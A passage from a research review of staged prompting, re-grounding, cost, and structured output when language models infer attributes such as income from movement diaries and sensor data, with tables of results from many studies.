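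The evidence comparing lists with prose is weaker. On MATH-500, lists scored about 5 points lower than prose on average, but two of the nine models did not show this pattern, and on GSM-Hard the format made little difference for three of the four models. Removing the mathematical vocabulary from the three-stage prompts also eliminated a large part of the loss from bare lists, between 11.5 and 35 points depending on the model. Asking for "numerical quantities" may not suit many MATH-500 problems, and an extraction prompt has to ask for the kind of information the data contain.

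Accuracy also depends on whether the receiving stage can reason before it answers. In a four-stage pipeline, ten of eleven models lost more accuracy when that stage had to output only an expression than when it could reason first. For gemma-4-12B, this restriction affected accuracy much more than what the sending stage wrote.

### Where to show the data again

If only one stage can see the original data again, an experiment by Bu and colleagues favors a later stage, even though later stages depend on earlier ones. In their pipeline, the second stage wrote a condensed list for the third. Showing the original data again to the third stage, or re-grounding it, worked better than re-grounding the second for all seven models on both benchmarks. For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, re-grounding the third stage recovered 23.5 of the 25.0 points that re-grounding every stage recovered. Re-grounding the second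 stage lowered that model's accuracy by 2.5 points, and it lowered accuracy for the other six models on that benchmark too.

This makes sense if the loss comes from the instruction to condense. A stage told to condense will leave things out however much input it receives, but the stage that reads the list can look up what is missing.

They also tested a rule for predicting, from the prompts alone, which stage would lose accuracy. They fixed their predictions before running two new pipelines, and the rule failed. A developer therefore has to find the stage that loses accuracy by re-grounding one stage at a time and measuring the change.

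### Does the loss carry over to data?

A staged prompt whose extraction stage passes on only a list of features resembles the worst combination in these experiments. This is an inference, since the study did not include diaries or other records.

HiCoTraj's extraction stage treats places, times, geographic spread and sequences as separate kinds of feature. A model could reasonably write "Places: Alder Street Elementary, Lupita's Kitchen" under one heading and "Durations: 72 to 569 minutes" under another. Every fact would be correct, but a model given only this list in a later call couldn't tell whether the person teaches at the school and eats at the restaurant, or works at the restaurant and visits the school. NUMOSIM labels both places "Work", so the activity labels wouldn't distinguish the two cases. An instruction to keep each duration with its place and day would be equivalent to the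 relationships clause.

The loss would probably be smaller than in mathematics. A maths problem often becomes unsolvable when one relationship is missing, but a diary is repetitive, so five long weekdays at a school give much the same information as four. HiCoTraj's income accuracy was also only 29.3%, so it could not fall by 40 points.

Bu and colleagues report one clean test outside mathematics, a letter-manipulation task called LastLetter, with results for two models. The table shows the points lost in the strict version.

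| Model and first-stage instruction | MATH-500 | LastLetter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, condensed list | 27.0 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, condensed list | 17.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prose with relationships | 15.5 | −5.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, prose with relationships | 18.5 | 7.5 |

The loss was smaller on LastLetter in all four comparisons, and in one of them the strict version did better. Four comparisons on two small models are too few to estimate the size of the effect, and Bu and colleagues describe the result as showing only its direction.

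They also cite a 2023 experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, who tested a Claude model on four question-answering tasks. Accuracy was 86.0% with one chain of thought, 85.6% when the model answered subquestions in a shared context, and 81.8% when it answered each subquestion in a separate context. Separating the contexts changed both the number of calls and what each call received, so either change could explain the 3.8-point drop. Still, a researcher working with diaries should expect a drop closer to 3.8 points than to 40.

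### Two older results in favour of separate calls

*Answering Questions in Stages* (Roegiest and Chitta, 2024) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo on multiple-choice questions about contract clauses, such as which events excuse a party from its obligations. In the two-call version, the first call summarised the information in the clause relevant to the question, and the second chose the answers from that summary without access to the clause. An improved version also gave the first call detailed rules and the answer options. The table shows how often, in percent, each model chose exactly the right set of options, with GPT-4o first and GPT-4 Turbo second.

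| Clause | One call | Two calls | Two calls, first call has the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of control | 47 / 55 | 51 / 50 | 57 / 66 |
| Assignment | 84 / 81 | 73 / 84 | 83 / 80 |
| Insurance | 51 / 51 | 51 / 44 | 58 / 54 |
| Force majeure | 68 / 73 | 54 / 57 | 68 / 73 |

The plain two-call version did worse than one call in five of the eight comparisons. Its summaries seem to have dropped information, most visibly for force majeure, the clause about unforeseeable events. One option for that clause is that it contains catch-all wording, such as "any other event beyond a party's control". GPT-4o found 98% of these cases with one call, 67% with the plain summaries, and all of them when the first call had the options. Bu and colleagues measured the same kind of loss, but this task is much closer to inference over data.

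The improved version raised accuracy by 3 to 11 points on two clauses and did not improve it on the other two. But its first call often selected answers from the options, so much of the inference had already happened there. The one-call prompts also asked only for the answer, so some of the gain may come from writing an analysis rather than from using several calls. However, when Roegiest and Chitta added an explanation to the one-call prompt for change of control, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 15 points.

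*Prompt Chaining or Stepwise Prompt?* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) compared drafting, criticising and improving a summary in three separate calls with doing all three steps in one prompt. GPT-4 summarised 100 news articles each way, and another GPT-4 call compared each result with a summary written in a single step. The separate calls won 77 comparisons and lost 9, while the three-step prompt won 53 and lost 18.

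They attribute this to a "simulated refinement process", in which a model asked for a draft and a critique in the same prompt writes a weaker draft so that it has something to correct. For the two weaker models they tested, the single prompt did produce poorer drafts than separate calls. GPT-3.5 also critiqued its own drafts better with the single prompt, as one would expect if the flaws were easy to find.

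The judge may have exaggerated the difference. The summaries from separate calls averaged 174 words, against 146 for the single prompt, and language models acting as judges may favour longer answers. Two postgraduate students also compared 30 pairs of summaries for each of three models. For GPT-4, they preferred the separate calls 14 times and the single prompt 8 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all three models, they preferred the separate calls in 41 of the 61 comparisons that had a winner.

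If a model shapes its draft to suit a later critique, it could also shape its extracted facts to suit an answer it has already guessed. This is the best argument for running extraction in its own call, without showing the model the question. Neither study tested extraction this way.

### Newer tests

Recent results with small models are mixed, partly because the formats differ. In *EffGen* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B completed 86% of research, analysis and coding tasks with chains of three or four steps, and 62.5% with single-step prompts. Some of that gain may come from spelling out the steps rather than from splitting them across calls.

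*Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (Prajapati and Mohite, 2026) compares a single direct call with a five-stage pipeline using the same model. On grade-school maths, the direct call scored 75.0%, while the pipeline scored 45.0% when its stages passed each other JSON and 82.0% when they passed plain text. The model produced invalid JSON 30% to 40% of the time, which left the next stage with fragments to work from. On coding tasks, the plain-text pipeline scored 81.7% and the direct call 96.3%.

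Their best maths score, 86.2%, came from using one call to solve the problem and a second to check it. The title credits the second call, but the first call alone scored 85.4%, so most of the improvement over the direct prompt came from different wording. For models of the size that Xie and colleagues used, it seems wise to pass plain text between calls and produce structured output only in the last one.

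Cho (2026) tested even smaller models in *It's Not the Size*. A four-stage pipeline raised one model's score from 16 to 20 out of 21 tasks and lowered another's from 20 to 18. Each task ran only once, so these differences may be noise.

Evidence that chains are more reliable can be equally thin. *Prompt Chaining in Practice* (Lazarev, 2025) reports a 100% success rate for a three-stage chain of prompts that writes research digests, against 50% for a single prompt. But Lazarev ran the chain once and the single prompt six times. A chain that fails half the time would have a 50% chance of succeeding on a single run.

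Two studies of extraction found no benefit from using several calls. *Are You Sure You're Positive?* (2025) looked at finding the topics and opinions in reviews, and in its preliminary experiments a separate call for each element did no better than one prompt with numbered instructions. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) tested pipelines of two to six calls for finding identifying details in clinical notes, and none had a higher F1 score than the best single call.

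The strongest model in these comparisons also gained nothing from separate calls. Zettl and Gosmar (2026), in *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend*, had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt 135 coding tasks either in one call or with a planner, a coder and a reviewer in separate calls. The pipeline scored 0.5 to 1.5 points lower, depending on how the calls were connected, and both differences were within the range of chance. Opus 5.5 reasons before every reply, so a single call already includes some planning and checking.

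### Cost and delay

Separate calls cost more because the model reads the same material several times and reasons from scratch in each call. In Zettl and Gosmar's experiment, the pipeline cost 3.2 times as much as one call and took 3.2 times as long. A typical class-writing task took 26 seconds instead of 8. The pipeline read almost five times as much text and wrote almost three times as much.

Re-reading the input matters more for data than for code, because diaries are long and answers are short. Suppose each diary is 3,000 tokens long and each of three stages writes 300 tokens. The table uses Opus 5.5's October 2026 prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. It leaves out the instructions and any hidden reasoning.

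| Arrangement | Input tokens per diary | Cost for 6,000 diaries |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 3,000 | $180 |
| Three calls, latest output only | 3,600 | $194 |
| Three calls, diary shown again to the last | 6,600 | $266 |
| Conversation with three messages | 9,900 | $346 |

The cheapest chain is the most likely to lose information. Actual costs would be higher for all three multi-call arrangements because the model reasons again in each call.

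A developer can try to save money by giving some stages to a cheaper model. Zettl and Gosmar worked out when this pays, counting only output tokens. Let α be the pipeline's output relative to a single call's, *f* the share of that output that the cheap model writes, and *r* the cheap model's price relative to the strong model's. The pipeline is cheaper than one call to the strong model if

> α × [(1 − *f*) + *f* × *r*] < 1

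If the pipeline writes three times as much as a single call and the cheap model costs a fifth as much per token, the cheap model has to write more than 83% of the output for the pipeline to save money. Extraction alone is unlikely to reach that share.

Their own test shows that even this estimate can be optimistic. Claude Haiku 5.5, at a fortieth of the price, took over planning and reviewing and wrote 74% of the output, above the 68% the formula required. The pipeline still cost 27% more than one call to Opus 5.5, partly because Haiku reasoned at greater length than Opus had in the same roles. Its solve rate was also 8.1 percentage points lower.

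Running calls in parallel reduces delay but not cost. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), several agents working in parallel took 1.31 times as long as one agent and cost 2.02 times as much. Extraction, analysis and inference can't run in parallel because each stage depends on the output of the one before, but OAK-Mind's four descriptions of sleep, activity, movement and phone use could be generated that way.

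A researcher who wants to extract facts without the question influencing them probably needs only two calls. The first would receive the diary and the extraction instruction, with no mention of income, and ordinary code could then check the listed times and places against the diary. The second would receive the diary and the extracted facts, and do both the analysis and the inference. At the prices above, this would cost about $259 for 6,000 diaries, $79 more than a single call. The evidence for this design comes from work on mathematics, contracts and summaries, so it needs a test against a single call on the same diaries before anyone pays the extra cost.

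## Which parts of the work should be left to code or a trained model?

Code should do the arithmetic and write the final fields, and a trained classifier should make the decision when there are enough labelled cases to train one. A language model is most useful for the steps in between, such as recognising a discount shop by its name or relating a change in a sensor reading to a possible cause. Most of the evidence comes from sensor readings, which are more numerical than movement diaries, so the case against using a language model is probably weaker for diaries.

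### Do summary statistics help a model find faults?

In *Exploring LLM-Based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (2025), Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues at Hitachi tested whether language models could spot faults in a heating and cooling system. They simulated ten days of hourly readings from nine sensors, with refrigerant leaks, compressor faults and blocked filters that sometimes overlapped. A model received 24 to 48 hours of readings and judged whether the latest hour was abnormal. The input was a raw table, summary statistics (such as the mean, range, quartiles and trend), or both.

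They conclude that models do best with summary statistics. These are scores for GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, when it also had a sample of normal operation in the same form:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with summary statistics | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Model with raw table | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Rule-based program | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

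Let *p* be the share of hours that were abnormal and *f* the share that were false alarms. Because the program missed no abnormal hours, its accuracy is 1 − *f* = 0.73 and its precision is *p* ÷ (*p* + *f*) = 0.73. So *f* is 0.27 and *p* is 0.73. These add up to 1, so the program flagged every hour, allowing for rounding. Always answering "anomaly" would get the same scores.

With summary statistics, GPT-4.1-nano did nearly the same thing, flagging about 99% of hours. With the raw table, it flagged 84% of the abnormal hours and about 77% of the normal ones. This slightly suggests that it could tell them apart, but the gap comes to four or five normal hours and could easily be chance. Lee and colleagues prefer F1 to accuracy because the classes are unbalanced. But F1 doesn't count normal hours that are correctly left unflagged, so when anomalies are the common class, a model can score well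 by flagging every hour. The study therefore doesn't show that statistics help.

It doesn't show that code is better, either. The program raised an alarm if any sensor went outside its normal range, varied more than usual or shifted suddenly, and at least one of the nine sensors apparently always did. A coded rule works well only if its thresholds are well chosen.

Code should do the comparisons as well as the averages. In one response, a model justified a false alarm by writing that an airflow of 1,000 was well above the previous maximum, which was also 1,000, even though the statistics in the prompt were correct. Code should make that comparison and give the model a line such as "airflow equals its previous maximum".

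### One model or several specialists?

Lee and colleagues also had models identify which of the three faults were present, using either one prompt for all three or a separate specialist prompt for each. They report that the specialist prompts did better, with an F1 score of 0.59 against 0.58 for the single prompt when both used GPT-4o. But the specialist prompts raised many more false alarms as well as finding more of the real faults, and accuracy fell from about 0.69 to 0.56.

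A program that never reported a fault had an accuracy of 0.71, so each fault was absent about 71% of the time on average. GPT-4.1-nano's specialists had a precision of 0.29, a recall of about 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.29, roughly what they would have scored by answering "yes" to every question. A specialist that is asked only about leaks can't attribute a symptom to a blocked filter, which may explain their many false alarms.

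Feedback didn't correct this tendency. In another test, the prompt included the correct answers from earlier rounds, but most models still reported faults throughout a long period that had none.

### Numbers, code or both

*Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) provides better evidence on extraction. Models answered multiple-choice questions about patterns, noise and anomalies in time series, using the raw numbers, Python code they wrote to query the data, or both. The table shows their accuracy in percent.

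| Model and question set | Raw numbers | Code | Both | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, TimeSeriesExam | 65.3 | 70.4 | 78.0 | 40.1 |
| qwen3-next-80b, TimeSeriesExam | 63.5 | 56.4 | 68.1 | 40.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b, TSFU | 55.6 | 63.0 | 65.6 | 29.3 |

Having both gave the best results in all three rows. Code alone helped gpt-oss-120b but hurt qwen3-next-80b, which is weaker at coding. A limit on reasoning length probably exaggerates the benefit for gpt-oss-120b, because on TimeSeriesExam it cut off 26.8% of the model's answers from raw numbers but only 4.2% with code.

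On TSFU, models did better with code on questions about trends and correlations, but better with raw numbers on sudden breaks in a series. The models with code usually chose a suitable statistical test but often misread the result.

These models wrote new code for every question. A researcher with 6,000 diaries can instead write the code once, check it and run it on all of them. This avoids the problem qwen3-next-80b had. The results also support showing the model both the computed figures and the data, as HiCoTraj does with its chronicle and precomputed summaries.

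### Describing what the numbers mean

The analysis stage is harder to hand over, because code can find that a sensor is behaving oddly but can't easily explain what that suggests. In *S2S-FDD* (Li and Zhao, 2026), a program learns from 500 normal samples how the sensors on an industrial test rig usually vary together, estimates what each one should be reading, and selects those that deviate most or earliest. A language model describes each selected sensor in at most 100 words, with an instruction not to speculate about causes. A later call compares the descriptions with known faults and can request data from other sensors before it answers.

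With DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the system diagnosed 10 of 13 cases correctly. The three models that weren't trained to reason got only three or four right, and guessing among the five fault types would get two or three. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's accuracy is wide, from about 46% to 95%. Li and Zhao tested no trained classifier and no version without the program, so the experiment doesn't isolate what the language model or the program contributed. They also took their fault descriptions from the paper that introduced the test data, which may have made the cases easier than new ones would be.

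A weak model's descriptions may not be specific to the data. Zhou and colleagues asked models which patterns distinguished the classes in 11 time-series datasets. GPT-4o-mini gave much the same answer every time, naming features such as trend, amplitude and volatility, while DeepSeek-R1 named different features for different datasets.

Even a good description of the data doesn't fully replace the data. In *SenTSR-Bench* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), models answered 330 multiple-choice questions about real sensor recordings from industrial machines. A small specialist model, trained on 6,000 synthetic questions, scored 55.1%, and Claude 3.7 scored 53.1%. Inserting the specialist's analysis at the start of Claude's reasoning raised its score to 65.0%. In a separate ablation, a general model did about 7% better than the specialist alone when it saw only the specialist's analysis, and about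 17% better when it also had the readings.

Claude was better at recognising what had happened (71% against 51%), but the specialist model was better at finding the cause (59% against 41%), probably because its training questions followed the same design as the test. Putting the specialist's analysis in an ordinary prompt helped less than inserting it into the reasoning. For models whose reasoning developers can't edit, He and colleagues wrapped the analysis in the thinking template recommended for that model.

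### Who should make the decision?

ReasonTSC, a three-round prompt from Zhou and colleagues, produced one of the largest reported gains for a structured prompt over data. Across 15 datasets, GPT-4o-mini classified 33.3% of time series correctly with plain chain-of-thought prompting and 65.8% with ReasonTSC. But the ReasonTSC prompt also includes the prediction and confidence scores of MOMENT, a time-series model that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned on the training data. MOMENT alone scored 64.4%.

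| Model | Plain chain of thought | ReasonTSC | Gain over MOMENT alone | MOMENT's answers changed | Changed answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.3% | 65.8% | 1.4 points | 2.8% | 65% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.7% | 67.2% | 2.8 points | 4.2% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.3% | 69.1% | 4.7 points | 9.4% | 68% |

GPT-4o-mini gained 32.5 points over plain chain-of-thought prompting, but it would have gained 31.1 by copying MOMENT every time. The language model's own contribution is the gain over MOMENT, which depends on how many answers it changes and how often each side is right about them:

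> gain = share changed × (model's accuracy − classifier's accuracy on the same cases)

For DeepSeek-R1, 4.7 = 9.4 × (0.68 − *a*), so MOMENT's accuracy, *a*, on the answers DeepSeek-R1 changed was about 0.18. This is approximate because the published figures are averages over the datasets, but it suggests that DeepSeek-R1 mostly changed wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini was less reliable with a second classifier, Chronos, where only 29% of its changes were right.

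The smallest of these gains may not be real. The second round of the prompt shows the model three series from the test set with their true labels, normally one the classifier got right and two it got wrong. On one dataset with 150 test series, the published percentages correspond to whole numbers of series only if all 150 were scored, so Zhou and colleagues apparently included the three examples. If the model recognised the two the classifier got wrong, it would gain 1.3 points there without any analysis, nearly as much as GPT-4o-mini's average gain.

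ReasonTSC depends heavily on the classifier. Removing the classifier's confidence scores lowered accuracy with DeepSeek-R1 by 8.3%, and removing its output altogether caused a large drop. With less of the classifier's output, the models also changed more answers and were right less often.

The prompt's structure seems to help on its own. According to an appendix, the three rounds improved Llama's accuracy by about 51% without the classifier, more than twice as much as plain chain-of-thought prompting did. If both improvements are relative to a plain request, that request must have scored less than the 38.7% in the table, so Llama would still score below 59% with the three rounds, short of MOMENT's 64.4%.

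### How many labels does a classifier need?

Zhou and colleagues emphasise that ReasonTSC is given only two labelled examples per class, but the classifier it uses was trained on the full training set. A researcher with the same labels could train a better classifier instead. TimesNet, a neural network for time series, averaged 73.8% on the 15 datasets without any language model. The closest ReasonTSC result was 72.8% with DeepSeek-R1, using whichever of the two classifiers had the higher test score on each dataset. With MOMENT as the classifier on every dataset, the average falls to 69.1%.

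A few dozen labels can be enough to train a model. Four of the datasets have only 30 to 36 training series. On these, TimesNet averaged 85.6%, compared with 80.5% for DeepSeek-R1 using the better classifier for each dataset. These are tidy series with three to six classes, and inferring income from movements would need more labels because the two are more weakly related. Still, the small transformer that Xie and colleagues trained on movement data beat HiCoTraj on income and education at every amount of data they tried.

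Schumacher, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification*, also found that labels matter more than prompts. Three open models prompted to classify time series from six datasets had average F1 scores between 0.15 and 0.26, below the 0.30 for random guessing. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the same models' internal activations, scored between 0.61 and 0.67.

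They conclude that the models represent the patterns well but can't express them when prompted. However, a probe on a model with random weights scored 0.58, so most of the improvement came from training on labels rather than from what the models had learned. Models built for time series scored between 0.76 and 0.79.

Simple prompts also do badly in forecasting. *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (2026) compares four small language models with two time-series models on daily environmental data. The time-series models had average squared errors of 0.48 and 0.42, while the language models had errors between 1.0 and 8.1 when prompted directly for a forecast. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning increased the error for three of the four language models, to more than 1,000 for two of them. But NEXUS, another method that uses the language model as the forecaster, had errors of about 0.34 with all four,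 lower than either time-series model alone. The prompts are therefore at least as responsible for the poor results as the models are.

These results all come from older or smaller models, and newer ones are better. *VRLLM* (2026) tested frontier models on 10,000 financial transactions without giving them any examples, and GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than earlier generations. But when the models had to score each transaction from 1 to 1,000, GPT-6 Astra used only 266 different values and Claude Fable 5.1 only 114. Many transactions therefore tied, which makes it harder to review the most suspicious ones first. A trained classifier usually gives much finer scores.

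Numerical forecasting models can't use news or policy announcements until something turns the text into features, as Xu et al. (2026) point out in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*. Place names in movement data pose the same problem, and Xie and colleagues' transformer didn't receive them.

A researcher could have a language model rate each distinct place, for example by how expensive it seems, and then train a classifier on those ratings together with the times and durations. The language model would read each place name once instead of 6,000 diaries, and the classifier would learn from the labels how much each rating matters. Nobody has tested this on movement data. A fair test would need real movements, because NUMOSIM's places may have no relation to income.

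### Writing the final fields

Code can also produce the final output. *LLM StructCore* (Zabolotnii, 2026) uses it to fill in a form with 134 fields from clinical notes about patients with shortness of breath. A typical note contains values for only about 12 of the fields. A language model summarises the note under nine headings, such as vital signs, medications and symptoms. Code then matches each line of the summary to a field, converts the value to an allowed term, drops some claims that lack evidence, and fills the remaining fields with "unknown". If the summary lists a heart rate of 105, marked "tachycardic", the code enters "tachycardic" in the heart rate field.

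With Mistral Large 3 writing the summaries, the system scored a macro F1 of 0.654 on 80 English notes and 0.691 on the Italian originals. On the hidden English test set it scored 0.63, against 0.68 for the best team. The split also made the output format much more reliable. In preliminary tests, a model with 4 billion parameters produced invalid JSON more than 30% of the time when it had to fill all 134 fields itself. When it had to write only the nine-part summary, its JSON was valid for all ten notes in a trial.

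Zabolotnii also had Claude fill in the fields from the summary, but it used words outside the allowed list, such as "present" instead of "y", and its results varied between runs. He reports that the code did better but gives no score for the Claude version.

Code can't recover a fact that the summary leaves out. Zabolotnii attributes more than 85% of errors to such omissions, but by his own counts they are at most 43% of the errors on the English notes, where the system entered 170 wrong values and missed 128 correct ones. Some of the wrong values came from the code itself. One rule, which infers cardiovascular disease from the patient's medications, produced 13 false positives in Italian.

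Code can safely reformat an answer, for example by converting an income estimate of $60,000 into the bracket "$35,000 to $75,000". But a rule that draws a conclusion, such as that someone has a low income because they visited a discount shop three times, needs testing just as a model's inference does.

### A default for each stage

| Stage | Default | Main evidence | Reason to do otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
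| Extraction from tables | Code calculates and compares, and the model receives the results together with the data | Rechtorík and colleagues: both together beat either alone in all three comparisons | The facts are in free text, which code reads poorly |
| Analysis | A strong reasoning model describes what code has found, with the data still available | He and colleagues: a text summary alone gave less than half the gain | The description adds nothing to the final accuracy and nobody will read it |
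| Inference | A trained classifier, if there are labels | Zhou and colleagues: TimesNet alone beat ReasonTSC | There are no labels, or the deciding evidence is in text |
| Final fields | Code | Zabolotnii: valid output even from a small model, though without a scored comparison | The field needs a judgement that rules can't express |

The evidence is strongest for the inference stage, where several studies agree, and weakest for analysis, where no study compared a model's descriptions with a fixed template filled in by code. Labelling 100 diaries would help even a researcher with too few labels to train a classifier, because it would show whether the staged prompt beats giving everyone the most common label.

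## Can the final structured answer and its confidence score be trusted?

A developer can ensure that a program can read the final answer, but the answer may still be wrong. Requiring a format usually reduces the accuracy of strong recent models only slightly, while small open models can lose several points. A confidence score written by the model means little until someone has compared it with correct labels, and Xie and colleagues publish no such comparison for HiCoTraj. A label such as an income bracket can also come largely from general associations the model has learned about people and places.

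### How developers get a fixed format

The simplest way to get a structured answer is to describe the fields and the allowed labels in the prompt. Models usually comply, but not always. In *EvOrderBench* (2026), models judge from video frames which of two events came first. Gemma 4 gave 238 answers that didn't exactly match an allowed label, mostly phrases such as "A before B" where the label was "A". Accepting four such phrases recovered 233 of these answers and raised its accuracy from 59.2% to 62.3%.

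Constrained decoding enforces the format. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. As Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe, the software blocks every token that would break the format, and the model chooses among the rest:

> new probability of an allowed token = its old probability ÷ total probability of all allowed tokens

Suppose a model filling in the income field gives "unclear" a probability of 60%, "middle" 25% and "low" 15%. If the format allows only HiCoTraj's six brackets, "unclear" is excluded and the remaining probabilities are rescaled, so "middle" rises to 25 ÷ 40 = 62.5% and "low" to 37.5%. The program then receives "middle", with no sign that the model's most likely answer was "unclear". A format for uncertain questions should therefore include a label for insufficient evidence.

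Enforcing a schema (a formal description of the allowed fields and values) does little to make an answer's meaning correct. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models that turn orders into JSON, with and without an enforced schema. gpt-oss-120b got the meaning right in 81.3% of cases with the schema and 83.0% without it. Qwen3-30B did so in 30.7% of cases with the schema and 31.3% without it. Chance could explain both differences.

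### Why the order of the fields matters

A model writes its fields in order, so a reasoning field that comes after the label can only justify the choice. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to join the last letters of several words. In JSON mode, which is meant to make the output valid JSON, every response put the answer field before the reasoning field.

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) found that GPT-4o scored 17.0% on hard competition mathematics when the format had only an answer field and 58.7% when a reasoning field came first. The other three models scored little or no lower with the answer-only format. They may have reasoned before writing the JSON despite the instruction, as many models did when Ariel and colleagues asked for answers without working.

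HiCoTraj's final output also puts the label before the evidence, but this does less harm than in a single-stage prompt because the model has already written out the facts and patterns.

### The dispute over format and accuracy

Tam and colleagues started the dispute by comparing free text with JSON, XML and YAML on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. They concluded that format restrictions hurt reasoning, and that stricter ones generally hurt it more. On grade-school maths problems, Llama 3 8B scored 75.1% in free text and 48.9% with a JSON schema in the prompt, while Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4%.

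Some of this loss probably came from parsing failures. They report that 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON responses and 23% of Llama's on these problems could not be parsed. They argue that parsing errors are not the main cause. That fits Claude 3 Haiku much less well than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had almost no parsing errors but still lost 27 points of accuracy.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied for .txt, a company that makes software for structured output. He found that one of the JSON prompts never mentioned JSON or named the fields. He rewrote the prompts and retested Llama 3 8B on the three reasoning tasks, where structured output did slightly better than unstructured output each time (78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%). These results rebut the claim of a large loss, but they don't show a gain, because the largest difference, four points on a 150-question test, amounts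 to six answers.

Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, reran both sides' experiments. Kurt's result held for Llama 3 8B but not for GPT-4o-mini. On a task that involves tracking objects as people swap them, GPT-4o-mini scored 95.1% in free text and 89.8% with an enforced schema. The gap grew when the prompt included three solved examples, with scores of 92.7% and 65.9% respectively.

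On classification tasks, however, Tam and colleagues found in 2024 that JSON mode was competitive with free text and sometimes better. It clearly helped Gemini 1.5 Flash choose among 49 possible diagnoses from a patient's profile. Choosing an income bracket from a diary is closer to that task than to a maths problem.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later studies looked for the source of the loss. Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, tested 11 models and found that constrained decoding often helped base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, but often hurt instruction-tuned models on text-generation tasks.

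Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. They gave ten models problems in mathematics, science and logic, first in free text and then in four formats, with and without constrained decoding. Across the six open models, a prompt with full format instructions lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6. When the format was only requested, three of the four commercial models lost no accuracy on average; the exception was GPT-5 nano, the oldest of the four.

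*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite cause. Requesting JSON changed the accuracy of three models by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 25.3 points. The only model in both studies, Qwen3-8B, lost a similar amount from enforcement in each, about 2 points in the first and 1.2 in the second. The 25.3-point loss was for Llama 3.1 8B, which Lee and colleagues didn't test. Enforcement therefore seems to reduce accuracy slightly for some models and severely for others, so a developer has to measure the effect on the model they plan to use.

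Fan's experiments suggest that how much writing a format requires matters more than the format itself. His longest JSON schema required the model to restate the problem, list every value, name possible pitfalls and check each step. A control prompt required the same content in prose. The table shows accuracy in percent on the hard mathematics problems.

| Model | Short step-by-step prompt | Same content in prose | Long JSON schema |
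|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Haiku's loss came mostly from a length limit, which cut off 49% of its JSON responses. With four times the limit, it scored 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini had no responses cut off and didn't recover with a higher limit. With a short schema containing only reasoning and answer fields, neither model's score dropped noticeably. Sonnet's stability is less certain than the table suggests, because two later runs with the long schema scored 60% and 63%. Fan attributes this to changes in how the company served the model.

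Fan, as well as Lee and colleagues, found that models do better when they reason freely first and put the answer into the format afterwards. With this approach, Haiku recovered 80% of what it had lost and GPT-4o-mini recovered 87%. In Lee and colleagues' tests, moving the formatting to a second call significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two.

A staged prompt can do this without an extra call if the extraction and analysis stages are in plain text and only the inference stage has fixed fields. A prompt that requires many JSON fields in every stage resembles Fan's long schema. But most of these tests used mathematics and logic, and the loss of accuracy may be smaller for diaries. In Fan's single run on law questions, the long schema raised Haiku's accuracy by 15 points, apparently because it made the model consider every option.

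### Answers that don't fit the categories

A model can also give an answer that matches none of the allowed categories. Yu and Luo (2024) call such answers off-target in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Demographic Inference with Large Multimodal Models*, where they had models infer age, gender and ethnicity from photographs of faces. Their staged prompt had the model describe the face, guess the person's name, and then use both to answer.

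| Model | Off-target, plain prompt | Off-target, staged prompt | Age accuracy, plain | Age accuracy, staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPTv2 | 18.4% | 6.8% | 31.6% | 47.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 17.1% | 5.5% | 29.1% | 43.4% |
| InternLM | 0.1% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 56.8% |
| LLaVA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.9% | 57.7% |

The stages reduced off-target answers by about two thirds for the two models that had the problem. They also raised accuracy by 7 to 8 points for the two models that didn't, so fewer off-target answers can't explain the whole gain. This is some of the better evidence for staged prompts in demographic inference, although the models are old and the data are photographs.

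The off-target rates understate the problem, because Yu and Luo repeated each question up to five times until the model gave a valid answer. If it never did, a separate program chose the category most similar to what the model had written. This makes scoring possible, but the resulting guess looks like any other label. A researcher should keep the first response, count the retries and mark every label a program assigned.

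### What a confidence score should mean

HiCoTraj prompts the model for a confidence score from 1 to 5. The scores are calibrated if answers with a given score are right as often as that score implies. In the invented example below, a researcher takes 5 to mean a 90% chance of being right, 3 to mean 50% and 1 to mean 10%. The researcher knows the true incomes of 100 people.

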